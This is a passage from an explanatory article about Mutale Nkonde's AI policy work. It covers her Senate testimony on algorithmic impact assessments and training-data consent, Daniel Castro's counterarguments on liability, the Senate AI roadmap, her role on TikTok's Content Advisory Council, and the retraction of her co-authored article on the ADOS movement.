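The argument about hidden evidence is persuasive, and NAIAC had raised the same problem six months earlier. Product liability fits less well because it mainly compensates people for physical injuries and damaged property, so a rejected applicant would normally have to use discrimination law. Excess data collection also isn't much like a manufacturing mistake, since companies usually collect the data deliberately and from everyone. These objections affect the analogy more than the proposals, because Congress could require assessments and limit data collection without calling anything a defect.

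A harder problem is that companies would assess themselves, and they have an obvious interest in finding little wrong. Nkonde's call for trained civil servants partly addresses this, but under the 2025 bill those civil servants would normally see only the company's summary.

### Permission for training data

Nkonde cited *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023, as legal support for requiring permission. She said the foundation broke copyright law because nobody had asked the photographer Lynn Goldsmith for permission to make a silkscreen from her portrait of Prince. The ruling was narrower than that. It concerned the foundation's later licensing of one of Warhol's images to a magazine, which competed with Goldsmith's own licensing of the photograph. The Court did not decide whether Warhol had been entitled to make the work, and the case did not involve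 AI training.

Trial courts began to rule on AI training in 2025, with mixed results. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge found that a company had infringed copyright by using a competitor's legal summaries to train a search tool that didn't generate text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge held that training a chatbot on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a third judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to the market for their books, but warned that other authors might succeed with better evidence. These decisions don't support a general rule that companies need permission.

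Copyright is also an awkward way to protect privacy, because a person whose address appears on a website usually owns no copyright in the page. A privacy law would protect that person more directly, and Nkonde was asking for new legislation anyway.

### Castro's case against special rules for AI

Daniel Castro took a different view at the same forum. He was vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and directed its Center for Data Innovation, which had criticized the 2019 bill. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"*, he argued that AI worsens some old privacy problems but creates no fundamentally new ones. The United States had nearly 1,800 data breaches in 2022, for example, and a law covering only AI would not address most of that problem. He wanted one federal privacy law that covered every technology and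 overrode state laws. He also expected many fears about AI to fade, as he said fears about earlier technologies had.

Castro wanted to hold operators, the organizations that put a system to use, liable instead of the developers of the underlying model. A company that makes a language model can't foresee every use its customers will find for it, from answering complaints to giving medical advice. The operator chooses the use and can add safeguards. Courts and regulators would ask whether the operator had taken reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and penalties would be harsher for negligence.

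This is a good argument about general-purpose models, whose makers can't measure hiring bias properly until an employer decides what to ask the model and how to use the answers. The argument is weaker for a product built to screen job applicants, because the supplier knows the purpose and may be the only one with the training data and test results. An employer held solely responsible could be judged on a system it couldn't inspect.

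The 2025 bill gives duties both to the company making the decisions and to a supplier that expects its system to be used for them. It allows for either one lacking information the other holds, and requires each to document what it could not assess. Impact assessments would even help apply Castro's standard, because an employer that had tested its résumé filter could show what steps it took.

Castro and Nkonde agreed that the country needed a federal privacy law. So did another participant, Chris Lewis, according to Public Knowledge's *Chris Lewis Senate AI Insights Forums Testimony on Privacy and Liability*. They differed mainly over whether AI also needed its own rules.

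### The privacy bill and the Senate roadmap

Nkonde had recommended the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 to the senators as a model for data minimization. According to the Oxford Internet Institute profile, the bill's language on building impact assessments into product design came from the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and it had expired by the time of the forum. One obstacle was a dispute over whether it should override stronger state laws such as California's. Still, impact assessments had won far more Republican support as part of a general privacy bill than in any bill of their own.

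The four senators who ran the forums, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their roadmap on May 15, 2024. It supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" covering data minimization, consent and data brokers, which buy and sell personal information. This matched part of Nkonde's advice, though several other participants had asked for much the same thing.

The senators were noncommittal on her other proposals. They asked committees to consider whether AI developers and users needed new liability standards, and whether companies should have to be more open about training data. They suggested testing requirements for high-risk uses "if necessary". On disparate impact, they wrote only that "some have concerns" and encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect groups differently. Their section on privacy and liability did not mention the Algorithmic Accountability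 Act. They were much more definite about spending, with a goal of at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defense.

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) documented that IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but civil society groups were mostly critical. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted only three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Cody Venzke of the ACLU said acknowledging concerns about disparate impact was "not enough" and asked for mandatory audits and assessments. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, called the forums a "stalling tactic". Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was more positive. She called the roadmap a small first step and welcomed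 its support for data minimization, but thought its focus on innovation overshadowed the harms AI could cause.

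## TikTok's Content Advisory Council and other advisory roles

In 2020 Nkonde joined TikTok's Content Advisory Council to advise on content moderation, which means deciding which posts to remove, restrict or leave up. None of the bills she worked on has become law, but TikTok can change its own rules without waiting for Congress.

TikTok announced the council on March 18, 2020. Pappas (2020), in *Introducing the TikTok Content Advisory Council*, asked members for "unvarnished views" on the company's policies, including those on child safety, hate speech, misinformation and bullying. Pappas, who ran TikTok in the United States, named seven founding members:

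- Dawn Nunziato of George Washington University Law School, the chair and a specialist in free speech
- Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, on technology policy
- Hany Farid of UC Berkeley, on deepfakes and image forensics
- Mary Anne Franks of the University of Miami Law School, on discrimination, safety and online identity
- Vicki Harrison of Stanford, on child safety and young people's mental health
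- David Ryan Polgar of All Tech Is Human, on technology ethics
- Dan Schnur of USC and UC Berkeley, on political communication

The council was to meet TikTok's US leaders every few months, according to GW Law's *Nunziato Named Chair of TikTok Advisory Council* (2020). Its first meeting, planned for the end of March, would cover misinformation and election interference. TikTok had already banned political ads and hired outside fact-checkers, so it wanted members to assess its existing measures and suggest new ones. The company was also trying to reassure Americans about its Chinese ownership. The Express Tribune reported that TikTok said it stored US users' data in the United States and that China had no jurisdiction over content outside China.

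### What the council could change

If council members thought moderators were wrongly removing videos in which Black users repeated a racist insult to criticize it, they could explain the problem directly to executives and propose better instructions for moderators. TikTok could then adopt the proposal, test it or ignore it.

Facebook's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, can overrule the company on individual posts and publishes its decisions. Pappas's announcement gave TikTok's council no such power and didn't commit TikTok to publishing the council's advice or giving reasons for rejecting it. NAIAC couldn't force anyone to act either. But it published its recommendations, so outsiders could compare them with later policy, which is much harder to do with advice given privately to a company.

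When TikTok (2024) announced a new council for sub-Saharan Africa, it called the insights of its advisory councils around the world "invaluable". This praise covered nine regional councils as well as the US council, so it isn't evidence that the US members changed any particular policy.

### Nkonde's membership and the complaints of Black creators

Nkonde was not a founding member, so she must have joined after the March announcement, when TikTok planned to expand the council to about a dozen people. The witness biography published by U.S. Congress (2022) gives the year as 2020 but no month. An undated speaker biography for a United Nations event still lists her as a member and mentions her consultations with the White House under President Biden, so she had probably served for at least a year when it was written.

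TikTok faced complaints about its treatment of Black users during the council's first months. Users noticed that posts with the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd showed zero views, and accused the company of censoring Black people during the protests over Floyd's killing. TikTok apologized on June 1, according to Fortune's *TikTok apologizes after being accused of censoring black users* (2020). The complaints continued, and some creators told TIME that their audiences had shrunk after they posted in support of Black Lives Matter, or that TikTok applied its rules unfairly to Black users.

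A low view count can come from a display fault, a moderator's decision, the recommendation system or a video that people didn't like. To tell these apart, an adviser would need TikTok's internal data, such as how often it removed or recommended similar videos by Black and white creators. It is unclear whether Nkonde had joined by that summer, or what advice she gave TikTok about the complaints.

The council still existed in August 2024, when TikTok mentioned it in the announcement about Africa. EPIC's undated profile *Dawn Nunziato* describes Nunziato as the council's current chair. It is unclear whether the council continued after the later change in TikTok's US ownership.

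### The retracted article on Black voters

The council's first meeting covered misinformation and elections, which were also the subject of Nkonde's most disputed research. In *Disinformation creep*, Nkonde, Rodriguez, Cortana and colleagues (2021) studied American Descendants of Slavery (ADOS), a movement that Yvette Carnell and Antonio Moore founded in 2016. ADOS seeks reparations for Black Americans descended from people enslaved in the United States. The Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published the article in January 2021 and retracted it that December.

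The ten authors searched Twitter for posts from November 2019 through September 2020 that contained "ADOS" or either of two related terms, and collected about 534,000 tweets. They took daily counts from a separate set of 1.36 million tweets from Twitter's full stream of public posts. They described using software to sort tweets by topic before reading them closely. For the article, they picked a few tweets about breaking news that "best illustrated the point we wanted to make".

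They used "disinformation creep" to mean mixing real grievances with slight distortions of the news until people adopt a position that may harm their own interests. They argued that ADOS used this method to turn Black voters away from the Democratic Party in 2020. For instance, they read Carnell's phrase "borders matter" as a play on "Black Lives Matter" that used an antiracist slogan to oppose immigration. They also claimed that ADOS had largely ignored COVID-19 and that the death of the actor Chadwick Boseman had "barely registered" with its supporters.

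The paper's evidence complicates its claim about voting. It quotes Carnell telling CNN that ADOS had not encouraged anyone to stay home. She wanted supporters to vote for Democrats in other races but withhold their presidential vote unless the candidate offered a plan for reparations. That could have hurt Joe Biden, but withholding votes to win a concession is an ordinary political tactic. Calling it disinformation required evidence that the campaign misled people.

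In June 2021, ADOS published a rebuttal that denied using breaking news to manipulate Black voters and accused the progressive advocacy group MoveOn of running a "smear campaign", according to The Harvard Crimson. MoveOn employed five of the disputed article's ten authors and had supported the Democratic presidential campaign, as the article disclosed. ADOS also objected that the article left out the ADOS founders' extensive coverage of the coronavirus, according to EURweb's *Black movement ADOS demands apology from Harvard Kennedy School*.

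### Testing the article's claims

After ADOS complained, the journal asked a Harvard researcher to review the article and then commissioned a second review from Bruce Desmarais, a political scientist at Penn State. In *Post-publication review*, Desmarais (2021) found that the article's search could not support its claims about what ADOS supporters ignored. If someone posted ten tweets about the pandemic without mentioning ADOS and one about reparations that did, the search would find only the reparations tweet, and that person would seem to have no interest in the pandemic.

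Desmarais recovered about half of the original tweets, nearly 247,000. He then randomly chose 500 of the accounts that had posted them, giving more weight to the busiest, and collected their other tweets. From these he drew a second sample with the same number of tweets per day. He searched both samples for words connected with COVID-19 and Boseman.

| Subject | Share of the recovered tweets | Share of the wider sample |
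|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, whole period | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Boseman, the day after his death | About 4% | About 5% |

The real shares were probably higher, since people can discuss a subject without using the expected words. About 11% of tweets by 20 Senate candidates in the fall of 2020 were about COVID-19. Those candidates were public figures posting during a new wave of infections, so Desmarais did not think the lower figure for ADOS showed a "lack of concern". He considered 4% or 5% a lot of attention for one person. The paper had relied on the count for the day Boseman died, but the tweet announcing his death went out at 10 p.m. Eastern time, so most of the discussion came the next day.

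Desmarais left the interpretation of individual tweets to others. The Harvard reviewer questioned it and suggested a more innocent explanation for the pattern. Carnell and Moore might have posted about ADOS at a steady rate and attracted more attention when major news brought in a larger audience. Ruling this out would have required evidence that the two posted about ADOS more often around such events.

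HKS Misinformation Review withdrew the article because some of its main conclusions were not reliable or valid, according to its *Retraction note* (2021). The editors also accepted that their own review process had failed.

### Nkonde's account of the retraction

In a joint reply to the journal, Nkonde (2021) and her co-authors conceded that they had treated the founders' statements as representative of everyone who used the hashtag. They also conceded that the software analysis described in the article was early, exploratory work and not the source of its findings. They proposed a narrower claim, that the tweets with the most engagement around #ADOS concerned grievances about identity more than policy. They acknowledged that they could not prove anyone's intentions or show any effect outside Twitter.

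Even so, they called the retraction a "capitulation to harassment". They described a coordinated online attack by ADOS members in July 2021 on the authors and the institutions behind the research, and argued that the journal should have found any problems before publication. Five days before the retraction, Nkonde (2021) wrote to the journal on her own behalf and asked to correct the article instead. She warned that retracting it would damage the careers of Black women scholars and discourage others from studying groups that might attack them.

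Her Oxford Internet Institute profile later attributed the retraction to harassment by an unnamed "far right group". The complaint that led to the reviews came from ADOS, and the article itself described Carnell as a former Democratic staffer. Harassment may have pressured the journal, but it doesn't explain the gaps in the evidence, some of which the authors admitted. The retraction weakens Nkonde's research on misinformation, one of the council's main subjects. It has little bearing on her case for impact assessments, which doesn't depend on this study.

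In her letter, Nkonde also credited the research with helping Black-led groups around Philadelphia defeat "ADOS calls to boycott the election". The project had recruited local activists and media makers to spread messages against voter suppression under the hashtag #VoteDownCOVID. The article left the campaign's results for later work, and the authors said in their joint reply that they had no evidence the ADOS tweets had affected anything offline. The research may have helped the organizers plan their messages, but there is no sign that it changed how many people voted.

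According to EURweb's *Harvard school retracts paper attacking ADOS and its leadership*, Moore said the retraction did not repair the damage to his and Carnell's reputations. In an opinion essay for the Mississippi Free Press, Leo Carney, a co-founder of ADOS of Mississippi, wrote that the accusations had also hurt the organization's local outreach. Carnell and Moore sued Harvard, MoveOn and the authors for defamation in July 2022. The parties settled in May 2023, according to The College Fix's *Harvard ‘misinformation’ journal sued for defamation, false statements*.

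### Other consultations and shareholder campaigns

Nkonde's other advisory roles are less well documented publicly. The Oxford Internet Institute profile doesn't describe what AI for the People recommended at the United Nations roundtable in 2020 or to the UN Business and Technology Project in 2023.

In 2024, Nkonde attended the White House roundtable and helped the Congressional Black Caucus, whose members include Yvette Clarke, develop its AI platform. The platform sets out what the caucus supports, but passing any of it into law would require wider support in Congress.

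AI for the People turned to shareholder activism in 2025. Eligible shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, such as one asking it to report on bias in its products. Most of these votes are not binding, but they let critics raise an issue with other investors without waiting for the company to consult them. Nkonde's television news segment on shareholder activism over facial recognition had won a New York Emmy in 2021.
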